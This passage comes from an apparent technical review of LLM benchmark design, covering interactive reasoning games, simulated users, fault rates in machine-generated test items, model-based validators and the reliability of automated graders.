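| 9 (medium) | 420 | 4% | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| 12 (hard) | 3,498 | 0.5% | 15% | 100% | 38% |

The true ceilings may be lower, because a query rarely splits the possibilities exactly in half. For example, the second query in the game above left 16 of the 25 strings possible.

Li and colleagues treat the fall in scores from easy to hard as evidence that their difficulty levels work. But in this game the ceiling falls by half, so even a perfect player's score might well drop. The turn limit also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI's o3-mini had no clear lead with 5 turns but pulled ahead as the limit rose, particularly in information probing. Li and colleagues attribute this to its ability to use earlier replies. A low ceiling at 5 turns could produce the same pattern, since it leaves a strong model little room to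 outscore the others.

The maximum possible score differs between tasks. In Circle Finding, the reply is a distance with many decimal places, which can give far more than one bit of information. An average over ten such tasks therefore has no obvious maximum. Li and colleagues defend the turn limit by arguing that efficient reasoning is worth measuring, that gains on many tasks flatten out after about 10 turns, and that longer games can produce more text than a model can process. These are good reasons to limit the number of turns, but they don't justify averaging scores over three different limits. Their separate plots of accuracy at each limit, which cover five models, are easier to interpret.

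The count of possible strings also shows that a generator can run out of new items. The easy version of Find the Impostors has only 50 possible items, and the benchmark already uses 30 of them, although Li and colleagues say their generators can produce infinitely many.

### What people decided in MTR-Bench

People collected the seed tasks for MTR-Bench, including 32 from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and 8 from *New York Times* logic puzzles. They also invented the rules of interaction for each task, wrote a sample game, and developed the code that generates and runs the items. Several of their decisions affect what the scores mean.

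They set the difficulty levels by testing o3-mini on ten problems at each setting. For Find the Impostors, they first tried 6, 7 and 8 players, then changed the levels to 6, 9 and 12 because the scores were too similar. Ten problems give only a rough estimate, since a model that can solve half the problems at some setting could easily solve anywhere from three to seven out of ten. In the final comparison, o3-mini had the highest average accuracy. Because the tuning favoured settings that o3-mini could manage, the benchmark probably contains fewer tasks on which it would score near zero. No other model had that advantage, though its size is unknown.

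In strategic gaming, the opponent chooses its moves at random. On the easy level, o3-mini won 85% of these games and scored 39% to 60% in the other three classes. A random opponent seldom exploits a careless move, so winning is weak evidence of planning ahead. Li and colleagues chose random play because many models struggled even against a random opponent, and they list stronger opponents as future work. They also state that neither side can win Knight Battle in one move. But their published pseudocode checks only that the knights start on different squares and away from the targets, so the model's knight could start within reach of the opponent's and capture it immediately.

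Random moves also make a single run less repeatable. Li and colleagues call the environment deterministic and report one run per item, but the opponent moves randomly, and at least one tested model, DeepSeek's R1, also generated text with some randomness. When they ran R1 repeatedly on four tasks, its scores had standard deviations of about 0.2 to 1 percentage point, which suggests that its single-run scores on those tasks are fairly repeatable.

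The monitor accepts only messages that match an exact pattern, such as "My Query: 1,2,3". A message in any other form uses up a turn, so a model can lose because of its formatting. The invalid rate counts these messages, but it also counts illegal moves, such as moving a knight off the board. In Maze Navigation it also counts hitting an obstacle, which a model may do while sensibly testing which way its controls work. A high invalid rate can therefore reflect poor formatting, poor reasoning or bad luck.

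Finally, nobody measured how well people do at these games. Li and colleagues use Codeforces difficulty ratings instead. The 32 contest problems have an average rating of 2,453, which is difficult even for expert programmers. However, a contest problem requires a program that solves every case, including very large ones, while MTR-Bench requires only the solution to one small case. A patient person could win the six-player game above by crossing off strings on paper. The ratings also don't cover the eight newspaper puzzles.

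### TurnBench, where people played too

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models with people in *TurnBench-MS*. Their benchmark, TurnBench, has 540 games based on the board game *Turing Machine*. The player has to find a three-digit code made of digits from 1 to 5. Each game has four to six rule cards, called verifiers in the board game, and each card has one active rule that is hidden from the player. In every round, the player proposes a code and tests it against up to three cards, each of which returns a pass or a fail. The player then submits a final answer or plays another round.

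For example, one card compares the yellow digit with the purple one. Its active rule may be that yellow is smaller, that they are equal, or that yellow is larger. If the player tests a code with yellow 4 and purple 3 and the card returns a fail, the rule cannot be that yellow is larger. The player then has to use more tests or clues from other cards to tell the other two rules apart.

Half of the games use a harder "Nightmare" mode. When the player tests a card, the result secretly comes from a different card, so the player also has to work out which card produced it.

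Five people who had never played the games before took part. Zhang and colleagues give human accuracy as 100%, but that is the best player's score. The average was 96% in normal mode and 94.2% in Nightmare mode, while the best models reached 81.5% and 17.8%. Those models date from 2025, so their scores show only that the games could separate models from people at the time. The Nightmare comparison also used just 45 games, so 17.8% means eight wins. Even so, the human results show that ordinary players can understand the instructions and solve the games, which Codeforces ratings cannot show.

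TurnBench also avoids two of the problems in MTR-Bench. It lets the model retry after a badly formatted message, and the game ends only when the player submits an answer, so a slow but careful player can keep testing. The player gets only one answer per game, and a random guess has a 1 in 125 chance of being right.

Because the software stores every card's active rule, Zhang and colleagues can check intermediate conclusions as well as the final code. If a model writes that the first card requires yellow to equal purple, they can compare this claim with the stored rule. They describe the method as rule-based, but a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracts the conclusions from the text and compares them with the rules. When people checked 120 outputs, they found Gemini had missed 13.7% of the conclusions but made very few errors on the ones it extracted.

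These checks show that a correct final answer can hide faulty reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini still won 32% of the games in which it never corrected its first mistake about a card. The checks are less informative about whether models notice their mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to leave 92% of its first mistakes uncorrected, but in 72% of cases it had stated no further conclusion about that card, so it may have corrected the mistake without writing that down.

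### Splitting one instruction across several turns

In ordinary conversation, people often begin with a vague request and add details later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) turned existing single-turn problems into such conversations by splitting each instruction into pieces they call shards.

One of their examples comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The original problem asks how long it will take Jay to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages give the rate, the target and finally the melting. A model that answers before the melting is mentioned will give three hours. It then has to revise its answer to 60 / (20 − 8) = 5 hours, because 8 snowballs melt every hour.

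GPT-4o-mini plays the user, so the conversations run without people. It can see all the pieces, chooses one that fits the conversation, and rephrases it. It also decides whether each response from the tested model contains an attempt at an answer and extracts that answer for grading. For most tasks, the grading is an automatic check, such as running the code. The conversation ends when the tested model gives a correct answer or the simulated user has revealed every piece.

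Preparing the pieces was only partly automated. GPT-4o proposed how to split the 600 instructions, and the researchers reviewed the proposals and edited them where necessary. They also inspected several hundred of the finished conversations. The simulated user or other software components made errors in fewer than 5% of these conversations, and put the tested model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2%.

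Across 15 models and six tasks, scores were on average 39% lower in the split conversations than when the model received the original instruction at once. When the model received all the pieces together as a list, it kept about 95% of its original score, so rewording the instruction and breaking it into pieces explain little of the drop. In another condition, the user repeated all the pieces in a final message at the end of the split conversation. GPT-4o then scored 76.6% on four of the tasks, compared with 59.1% without the reminder and 90.9% with the list alone. The final message contained all the information, so something earlier in the conversation must have caused the remaining gap. Laban and colleagues found that models relied too heavily on their own premature answers.

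The drop also depends on the type of task. When Laban and colleagues split a document for translation into groups of sentences, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as before. Each sentence could be translated separately, so later messages did not change the correct translation of earlier sentences.

Laban and colleagues conclude that models mainly become less reliable in these conversations, rather than less able. They ran each conversation ten times and defined

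A = 90th percentile of the scores

U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

where A stands for aptitude and U for unreliability. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%.

These measures exaggerate the contrast between aptitude and unreliability when an answer can score only 0 or 100, as in four of the six tasks. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it has the full instruction, but in only eight when the instruction is split. Its average score falls from 100 to 80. Its aptitude stays at 100 because the 90th percentile score is still 100, but its unreliability rises from 0 to 100 because the 10th percentile score drops to 0.

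*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) applied the same measures to question answering with document search, where answers can earn partial credit. Unreliability rose for all ten models, but only by 5.1 to 7.8 points. For GPT-4o-mini it rose about 40%, from 13.5 to 19.2. Because the tasks also differ, the scoring may not be the only reason for the smaller increase, but the result suggests that the larger increase in the original tests is specific to those tests.

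Other follow-ups also found a drop. *SCB* (2026) tested spoken conversation. Of the four commercial systems it tested, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on complete instructions, but its score fell from 85% to 55% when the instructions were split across turns. GPT-4o Realtime's score rose from 70% to 76.6%, the highest of the four on split instructions. However, it scored 81.6% when it received all the pieces in one turn. That is the fairer comparison because the wording is the same, and it shows a drop for GPT-4o Realtime too.

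In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models without special training still lost at least 31% on mathematics problems split across turns, but the training recovered 75% to 100% of that loss. Developers can use this training, so the 2025 figures are a poor guide to how newer models behave.

It is also unclear how large the drop would be with real users. Laban and colleagues expect it to be larger, because their simulated user never gets confused, gives up or leaves out something essential. But few people reveal exactly one small detail per message, so the simulation could also exaggerate the drop. In a smaller experiment on two models, Laban and colleagues varied the number of pieces from two to eight and found a drop even with two, which makes the unnatural pace a less likely explanation.

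Using real conversations removes the need for a simulated user but makes the comparison harder to control. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on questions and follow-ups from real patients. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, but part of that decline may have occurred because the follow-up questions were harder. Laban and colleagues gave the models the same problem in both conditions.

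### Simulated users compared with real people

Laban and colleagues found that the simulated user usually followed its script. Other researchers have tested whether simulated users behave like people, often with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer who asks the agent for something, such as returning an order or changing a flight. Software then compares the final state of the shop's or airline's database with the correct one.

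In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 of these tasks. They then ran the same agent on the same tasks with 31 simulated customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

The simulated customers tended to make the agent's job easier because they gave more details at once and were less likely to object when something went wrong. Only 1% of the messages from GPT-4o were short, compared with 29% of those from people, and about half were polite, compared with 15%. Customers who volunteer everything may be a particular problem for reasoning tasks, where part of the difficulty is working out what to ask.

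An obvious remedy is to train models specifically to imitate users. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, cites work in which assistants did worse when tested with such models, and takes this as a sign that more realistic users expose hidden weaknesses. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also saw agents succeed less often with four specialised models, but they think this was because the models were bad at following the instructions for their role. One model sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A lower score for the agent is therefore not enough to show that a simulated user is realistic.

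Changing the model that plays the customer can affect an agent's score as much as a real difference between agents. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks. The agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from those the agent failed in all five simulated runs to those it completed in all five, so its simulated success rate across the whole set was 50%. With American participants the rate was 45.2%, but the gap was larger at some difficulty levels. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people on the tasks it had always failed with simulated customers,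 and only 39.0% of the time on those it had completed in three of the five simulated runs.

Some of these differences probably come from how Seshadri and colleagues selected the tasks. A task may fail five times in a row by chance, and would probably succeed more often in another five runs even with the same simulated customer. Repeating the simulated runs on the chosen tasks would show how much of the gap remains.

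Task selection cannot explain the differences between groups of people, because all the groups drew from the same tasks. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A benchmark with one simulated customer gives a single success rate for both groups, so it doesn't show this difference.

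In both studies, people were acting out instructions. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that simulated users in such tests cannot decide that they no longer want the product. The human participants largely couldn't either, so even their results may differ from those of real customers.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, used 351 real sessions in which people had worked with an agent on websites, games, designs and other projects. They replayed these sessions with six simulated users and nine agents, and asked whether simulated and real users would rank the agents in the same order. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a statistic unrelated to τ-bench:

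τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in a different order) / all pairs

Nine agents form 36 pairs. The best simulated user ranked 30 of these pairs in the same order as real users did (τ = 0.67). A simulated user based on Claude Sonnet 5 matched on only 26 (τ = 0.44), even though it behaved more like real users, so realistic behaviour does not guarantee an accurate ranking. The true agreement may also be lower, because the same language model interpreted the reactions of both real and simulated users, and any bias it has would affect both rankings.

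The replays show how a simulated user can hide differences between agents. In one session, the user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced the image files, while another supplied only prompts for making them with a different program. The simulated user called both results "perfect". In another session, the real user had reported only that a program was not updating properly, but the simulated user found a programming error and told the agent how to fix it, which did part of the agent's reasoning.

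Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also tested whether existing checks on simulated users would catch such problems. They introduced ten faults on purpose, such as accepting broken work or favouring one agent. Four published sets of checks caught at most six of the ten, and none caught the favouritism. Their own checks caught all ten, but they had designed these checks with those faults in mind.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

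## How many machine-made items are faulty, and can models find the faults?

People who have checked samples of machine-made items have mostly found faults in 2% to 15% of them. The fault rate was near the bottom of that range for the programming problems by Garg and colleagues, and near the top for the questions that Shashidhar and colleagues generated from documents. The checkers applied different standards, so these percentages are only roughly comparable, but even a 5% fault rate is enough to change how a high score should be interpreted.

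### Four kinds of fault

An item has a wrong key when its stored answer is false. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical test question whose stored answer is that blood lactate falls during intense exercise, when it actually rises.

An ambiguous question has several reasonable readings, but the answer key allows only one. Some questions in the same medical test ask what is "second most common" without giving a place or year, although the answer depends on both.

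Some faulty items cannot be solved. In one Thai exam question, the right answer was "7 nouns", but the scanning software apparently misread the Thai numeral 7 as 3, which removed the correct option. Other questions refer to a chart or table that is missing. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also had no solution.

Programming benchmarks often have a fourth fault, a test that does not match the question. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts a list, but the test calls a function named "sort_items", a name that does not appear in the question. A correct program that uses another name will fail.

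Multiple-choice items can also have two correct options. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, has a model check for this separately. The model first solves the item without relying on the answer key, then labels every option correct, incorrect or ambiguous. If an option is unclear only because the question is unclear, the model records a fault in the question instead. Separating the two faults helps show whether to replace the option or the question.

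### How faulty items change a score

Let e be the share of items that are faulty, p the share of sound items a model gets right, and g the share of faulty items on which it is marked right anyway. Its score is

score = (1 − e) × p + e × g

A perfect reasoner has p = 1. If it never matches a wrong key, g is 0 and its score is 1 − e, the highest score possible through reasoning alone. The table shows the effect for g = 0.

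| Faulty items | Perfect reasoner | Model that solves 90% of sound items | Model that solves 80% of sound items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 5% | 95 | 85.5 | 76 |
| 12.4% | 87.6 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| 20% | 80 | 72 | 64 |

Faulty items matter most when a model scores high. If 10% of the items are faulty and a model that scores 85% is marked wrong on all of them, they account for 10 of the 15 points it lost. A study of that model's errors would then mostly be examining mistakes in the benchmark.

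If every model gets credit on faulty items at the same rate g, faults shrink the gaps between their scores but don't change their order. The order can change if one model tends to make the same mistakes as the generator. Suppose 10% of the keys are wrong. Model A solves 95% of the sound items and never matches a wrong key, so it scores 85.5%. Model B solves 92% of the sound items but matches 30% of the wrong keys, so it scores 82.8 + 3 = 85.8% and ranks above Model A.

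Some faults raise scores. A programming test that checks too little will pass incorrect programs, so g may be close to 1 on those items.

### The audit of AutoCodeBench

For *AutoCodeBench*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated 3,920 programming problems in 20 languages without human annotators. For six of the languages, the pipeline creates the solution before the question. A model turns real code into a self-contained solution and writes inputs for it. Software runs the solution on those inputs, and the outputs become the test. The model then writes a question to fit the solution and the test. For the other 14 languages, a model translates problems from the first six.

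The pipeline then drops any problem that a weaker model solves in all ten attempts. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, acts as a critic and discards problems whose tests do not match the questions.

As with InfoSynth, a question may still omit something the test requires, so Chou and colleagues hired six professional annotators to check problems in Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Go and Shell. The annotators judged 87.6% of the problems valid on average, from 83.5% in Python to 93.3% in Shell. The most common fault was an incomplete question, which left out, for example, a function name that the test used or the exact wording that it expected in unusual cases. Chou and colleagues noticed similar gaps in BigCodeBench, which people had annotated.

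By the formula above, a perfect programmer who never passed a faulty item would score about 87.6% in these six languages. Chou and colleagues found that 66.9% of the problems were solved by at least one of the models they tested and 33.1% by none. Faulty items could account for up to 12.4 of those 33.1 points, or more than a third. Chou and colleagues present the unsolved problems as room for models to improve, but some may be faulty items that even a perfect programmer would fail.

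The true share of faulty items could be higher than 12.4%. The annotators saw DeepSeek-R1's critique of each problem while they worked. The same model had already filtered the benchmark, so the annotators may have missed some of the faults that the model missed. They also assumed that each question was correct and checked the test against it, and they accepted tests that did not cover every boundary case. The audit did not include the 14 languages produced by translation.

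### BenchBench compares models as generators

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared how well different models write test items. Six models wrote items on topics summarized from four existing benchmarks, which cover computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts. Two more models wrote only English computer science items. Together, the eight models produced 16,669 items, which a panel of ten to twelve models answered. Programs marked most of the answers, and a language model graded the remaining 22%.

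Automatic checks rejected about 11% of the items. Some had the wrong format or no answer that could be graded. A separate model flagged others as ambiguous, badly posed or paired with a wrong answer key. The rejection rate varied by a factor of four between generators.

| Generator | Items rejected | Mean discrimination of remaining items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
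| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 |

An item's discrimination here is the correlation between models getting it right and doing well on the other items. It is high when strong models tend to get the item right and weak ones tend to get it wrong.

Across the six generators, the rejection rate and mean discrimination correlated at about −0.62. Zheng and colleagues conclude that generators that write more invalid items also write less informative ones. That is plausible, but six generators are very few, and without GPT-5 mini the correlation in the table weakens to about −0.15.

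A generator's rejection rate also depends on the subject and language. The checks rejected 23.9% of the computer science items that Llama 4 Maverick wrote in Chinese, but only 6.4% of those it wrote in English.

Two people audited a sample of 150 items, and both gave complete ratings for 146. Five of those items (3.4%) had a fatal flaw according to at least one rater. The raters agreed on 97.3% of the items, but mainly because both passed nearly everything. The figures imply that both found a fatal flaw in only one item. The sample deliberately mixed items of different quality, so 3.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The sample is also too small to show whether the automatic checks rejected the right items. Generators with higher rejection rates tended to have more fatal flaws, but the interval around that correlation runs from −0.57 to 1.00.

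Zheng and colleagues also tested whether models do better on items written by a model from the same family. In the English computer science set, five of the eight families did 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points better on their own items, Grok showed almost no difference, Qwen did 3.1 points worse, and Claude did 9.1 points worse. Zheng and colleagues point out that a gap can also arise because a family writes harder or easier items than the others. These results do not show a consistent advantage for a generator's own family, which would be a serious problem for automated benchmarks.

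### Why a broken benchmark can look hard

A low average score could mean the problems are difficult or the answer keys are wrong. Discrimination, which measures how well an item separates strong models from weak ones, helps to distinguish the two. On a difficult but sound item, the few models that succeed are mostly strong. If the key is wrong, strong models lose the mark for giving the right answer, while a weak model sometimes gains it by giving the same wrong answer as the key. Zheng and colleagues call this "difficulty-by-corruption".

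Filtering for difficulty can sharply raise the share of wrongly keyed items, because it tends to keep them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are wrongly keyed, and a strong model solves 90% of the sound items but is marked wrong on all 50 faulty ones. If a builder keeps only the items the model missed, 95 sound and 50 faulty, the faulty share rises from 5% to 34%.

Generators may also make more mistakes when they try to write hard items. In *BenchBench*, each generator labelled its items from level 1 (simple recall) to level 5 (multi-step reasoning). In Zheng and colleagues' published counts, the rejection rate rises with each level.

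| Intended difficulty | Items written | Items kept | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,272 | 2,174 | 4% |
| 2 | 4,072 | 3,819 | 6% |
| 3 | 5,350 | 4,784 | 11% |
| 4 | 3,421 | 2,872 | 16% |
| 5 | 1,554 | 1,244 | 20% |

The checks also rejected 19% of the items meant to trip models up, compared with 8% of ordinary items.

These figures have two possible explanations. Hard items may be faulty more often, because a generator cannot reliably write the key to a problem it cannot reliably solve. But the model that checks the items may also mistake a hard item for a faulty one. It is given a sample of the panel's answers along with the key, and on a hard item many of those answers will differ from the key even when the key is right. People would have to check the rejected items to find out which explanation is correct.

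### Can models replace human validators?

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, could make that kind of check because they had human judgments of every item. They studied grammar tests made of minimal pairs, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", in which only one sentence is meant to be acceptable. A model passes a pair if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

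They used 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, each judged by 12 native speakers. They counted a label as bad if no more than half of the judges chose the intended sentence. Nineteen of the English pairs (5.5%) and 112 of the French ones (6.6%) had bad labels. A bad label is not necessarily a mistake, since speakers of different dialects may disagree.

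Three models acted as validators: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna. In one version, each model chose the better sentence of a pair. In another, it rated every sentence separately from 1 to 5. Tang and Qu also took a majority vote of the three models' choices, which made seven validators in all. They compared these with panels of one, three and five human judges, using the remaining judges as the standard. They fixed the analysis before they had any output from the models. These are the English results:

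| Validator | Agreement with majority of remaining judges | Bad labels found |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Three people | 91.9% | 46% |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% |
| Models choosing a sentence | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% |
| Models rating sentences | 81.2–90.1% | 38–52% |

The models that chose a sentence agreed with the majority more often than five people did, but found less than half as many bad labels as one person did. This is possible because bad labels are rare. A validator that approved every English pair would agree with the majority about 94.5% of the time and find no bad labels, so high agreement is weak evidence that a validator can find them.

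Rating sentences found more bad labels but also wrongly flagged many more good ones. Tang and Qu scored the validators by combining the share of bad labels found with the share of flags that were correct. On the English pairs, six of the seven validators scored worse than a single person, and the seventh scored between one person and three people. The planned comparison with three people was inconclusive because there were only 19 bad English labels.

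Tang and Qu then tested the effect of deleting the flagged pairs. They ran ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on both datasets and used Gemini's ratings as the filter. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the models scored 18.9 points lower on those the filter flagged than on those it accepted (95% interval 15.8 to 22.1). Scores were lower on the flagged pairs for all 70 combinations of validator and tested model.

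Deleting the flagged pairs raised the models' scores by 5.6 points on average, while deleting the same number at random left them unchanged. In French, the filter removed 426 pairs, of which only 85 had bad labels, and missed another 27 bad labels. At most 2 of the 45 pairings of the ten models swapped places in the ranking. Such a filter therefore does little harm to rankings, but it makes all the models look closer to mastering the task than they are.

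People also tend to flag pairs that are hard for models. Pairs that one human judge flagged but most other judges supported were 13.7 points harder than the rest. When three judges did the flagging, the gap was 21.7 points, about the same as with Gemini's ratings. The models that chose a sentence flagged about as many pairs as the three judges did, and the pairs they flagged were 5.8 to 10.5 points harder than the judges' pairs.

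Tang and Qu repeated the experiment on 756 Dutch pairs with the same models and filter. The tested models scored 13.4 points lower on flagged pairs with supported labels, and filtering raised scores by 1.6 points more than random deletion did. The comparison with human judges was less clear in Dutch, where scores were about the same whether people or the model did the filtering.

### Would the same happen with reasoning items?

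The study concerns grammar, and its result would carry over to reasoning only if the validator and the tested models made mistakes on the same items. In grammar this may happen because they learned from similar text, though Tang and Qu did not test that explanation. In reasoning it could happen because a problem too hard for the validator is probably too hard for a weaker model as well.

Those shared mistakes would also have to persist when the validator works carefully. The validators in the grammar study had instructions to give their first impression without explanation. A validator of reasoning items can work through the problem, run code or attempt the problem several times, and may correct its own mistakes.

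There would also have to be no better check on the answer. In grammar, the standard is what speakers accept, so only they can settle a dispute, but a solver can settle one about a logic puzzle if the formal version matches the English. The risk is therefore greater for questions that a model writes from documents, where the answer key has no such check.

*AutoCodeBench* provides some indirect evidence about programming. When DeepSeek-R1 discarded problems it considered faulty, the scores of the five models tested at each stage rose by 4.9 to 7.5 points, and their ranking stayed the same. The grammar study found the same pattern, but a good filter would also produce it. If about a fifth of the problems were impossible and DeepSeek-R1 removed exactly those, scores would rise by roughly this much. The annotators checked problems in the finished benchmark, not the discarded ones, so their audit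 cannot show whether the discarded problems were faulty.

### Finding faults from patterns of answers

Another way to find faults is to look at which models get each item right. Truong and colleagues assume that a benchmark measures one ability, so models that succeed on one item should be more likely to succeed on the others. An item is suspect if its results have a low or negative correlation with results on the other items.

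Truong and colleagues applied this method to nine existing benchmarks, each with results from 40 to 91 models, and had reviewers inspect the 50 most suspicious items in each. In the best case, 42 of the 50 items (84%) were faulty. In GSM8K, the reviewer found 16 faulty items that an earlier manual revision had missed. The method works better with more models and more variety among them, and they recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations.

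Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that all items measure one ability may fail. If 95 items test arithmetic and five test spatial reasoning, the five may correlate poorly with the rest even though nothing is wrong with them. Deleting them automatically would make the benchmark narrower.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a more detailed model of how ability affects success. The probability that a model with ability θ matches the key is

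P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The value c is the success rate of very weak models, and d is the success rate of very strong ones. d should be close to 1 for a sound item but close to 0 for an item with a wrong key, because very strong models should almost never match that key.

Land and Bikel fit the curve to each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flag the item if d = 0 fits better. They used 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice questions or comparisons between responses. The method flagged 874 items. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had wrong labels. Overall, 81% of the flagged items were wrong or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the more than 18,000 unflagged items. That 3% is around 550 faults, so the method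 found a little more than half of all the faults.

These rates depend on reference labels from GPT-5.4, which considered other models' judgments when it made them. The labels are therefore not independent of the disagreement among strong models that the method looks for. Land and Bikel warn that the method cannot distinguish a wrong answer key from a wrong option that fools strong models. The method also needs many models. With only seven, the share of correct flags among the top 100 fell from 98% to 71%.

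The source of the labels seems to affect how often the method flags an item. It flagged fewer than 1% of mathematics questions whose answer keys came from older, established datasets. It flagged 10% of the factual comparisons that two LLM judges labelled, and 21% of the comparisons that programs labelled by checking whether a response followed instructions. These sets also differ in subject and format, so the labelling may not be the only cause.

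Like BenchMaker's repeated answers, both methods miss a wrong key when the generator and all the tested models make the same mistake.

### Having a model inspect each item

A model can also look for faults by reading the item itself, which does not require results from dozens of other models. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review 100 GSM8K items along with sample responses, and 98% of the items it called faulty really were. But this provides little evidence of how well o1 finds wrong keys or ambiguous questions, because about 28 of the roughly 30 faulty items had a grading problem, such as software that accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". Only about one had a wrong key and one was ambiguous.

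In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) tested models on a wider range of faults, using 19 rules that educators follow when they write multiple-choice questions, such as that a question must be clear and have only one best answer. On items from AI benchmarks, GPT-5 agreed with human labels 81% of the time, compared with 74% for a method that never reports a fault. On student exams, where faults were rarer, GPT-5 agreed 87% of the time, compared with 93% for the method that never reports a fault. As in the grammar study, the validator that finds nothing would rank higher on these exams if judged by agreement alone.

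Balepur and colleagues also found that automatic repairs can introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro used a model to add wrong options to an existing test to make it harder. Scores fell, but some of the new options were implausible and others were correct, which left items with more than one right answer.

Models can find faults that experts overlook. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), a model reviewed the tasks in a benchmark for AI agents after the benchmark's creators and nine experts had checked them over several rounds. The model found 12 defects that the creators then confirmed. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) flags items based on how models spread their probability over the answer options. This method found more faulty items than random inspection did, but missed too many to serve as a complete check.

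Several of these projects therefore use models to select which items people should check first. In *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026) had two models score each item on ten criteria. If either model gave fewer than seven points, or the two disagreed strongly, a native speaker made the final decision. This protects sound but difficult items from automatic deletion, though it does not catch faults that both models miss.

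To estimate how many faults remain, people also need to check a random sample of the items that no model flagged. If they check 300 and find no faults, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged items have a fault that a careful reader would notice.

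## How reliable are automated graders?

An automated grader can err by accepting a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or rejecting a correct one (a false rejection). Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. A grader that accepts 90 of 100 correct answers and 5 of 100 wrong ones has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

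Automated graders do well when the answer is short and the answer key is right, but much worse when the grade depends on the quality of an argument.

### Exact match and symbolic equivalence

The most mechanical grader, exact match, checks whether the answer and the key are the same string, usually after removing differences in spacing and capitals. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested exact match on 141 answers that two models gave to open-ended factual questions. Human annotators judged 115 correct and 26 wrong. Exact match accepted none of the wrong answers, but it rejected 48 of the correct ones (42%), often because they paraphrased the key or the key was incomplete.

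A looser rule, which accepts any response containing the key, rejected only 19 of the correct answers but accepted 2 of the wrong ones. It would accept "It was Lyon, not Paris" when the key is "Paris".

For mathematics, a symbolic checker uses algebra software to test whether a model's answer equals the answer key. It can accept 1/2 when the key is 0.5, or 2(x + 1) when the key is 2x + 2. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, found that even the best ones sometimes rejected correct solutions in unusual notation that a symbolic checker could handle. But a symbolic checker may also accept an unsolved problem as an answer. If a question asks for 17 × 24 and the model just writes "17 × 24", the checker may accept it because it equals 408.

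### Running code and checking proofs

Running a program against tests avoids the problem of wording, because very different programs can give the right outputs. But poorly chosen tests can pass incorrect programs. If the task is to find the median of a list and every test list has an odd number of entries, a program that sorts the list and returns a middle entry will pass, even if it returns 2 for the list [1, 2, 3, 10], whose median is 2.5. Tests can also reject correct programs, as happened when tests in AutoCodeBench called functions that the question had not named.

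A proof checker such as Lean verifies that every step of a proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. A proof that passes establishes the formal statement, but that statement may differ from the original problem if the translation was faulty.

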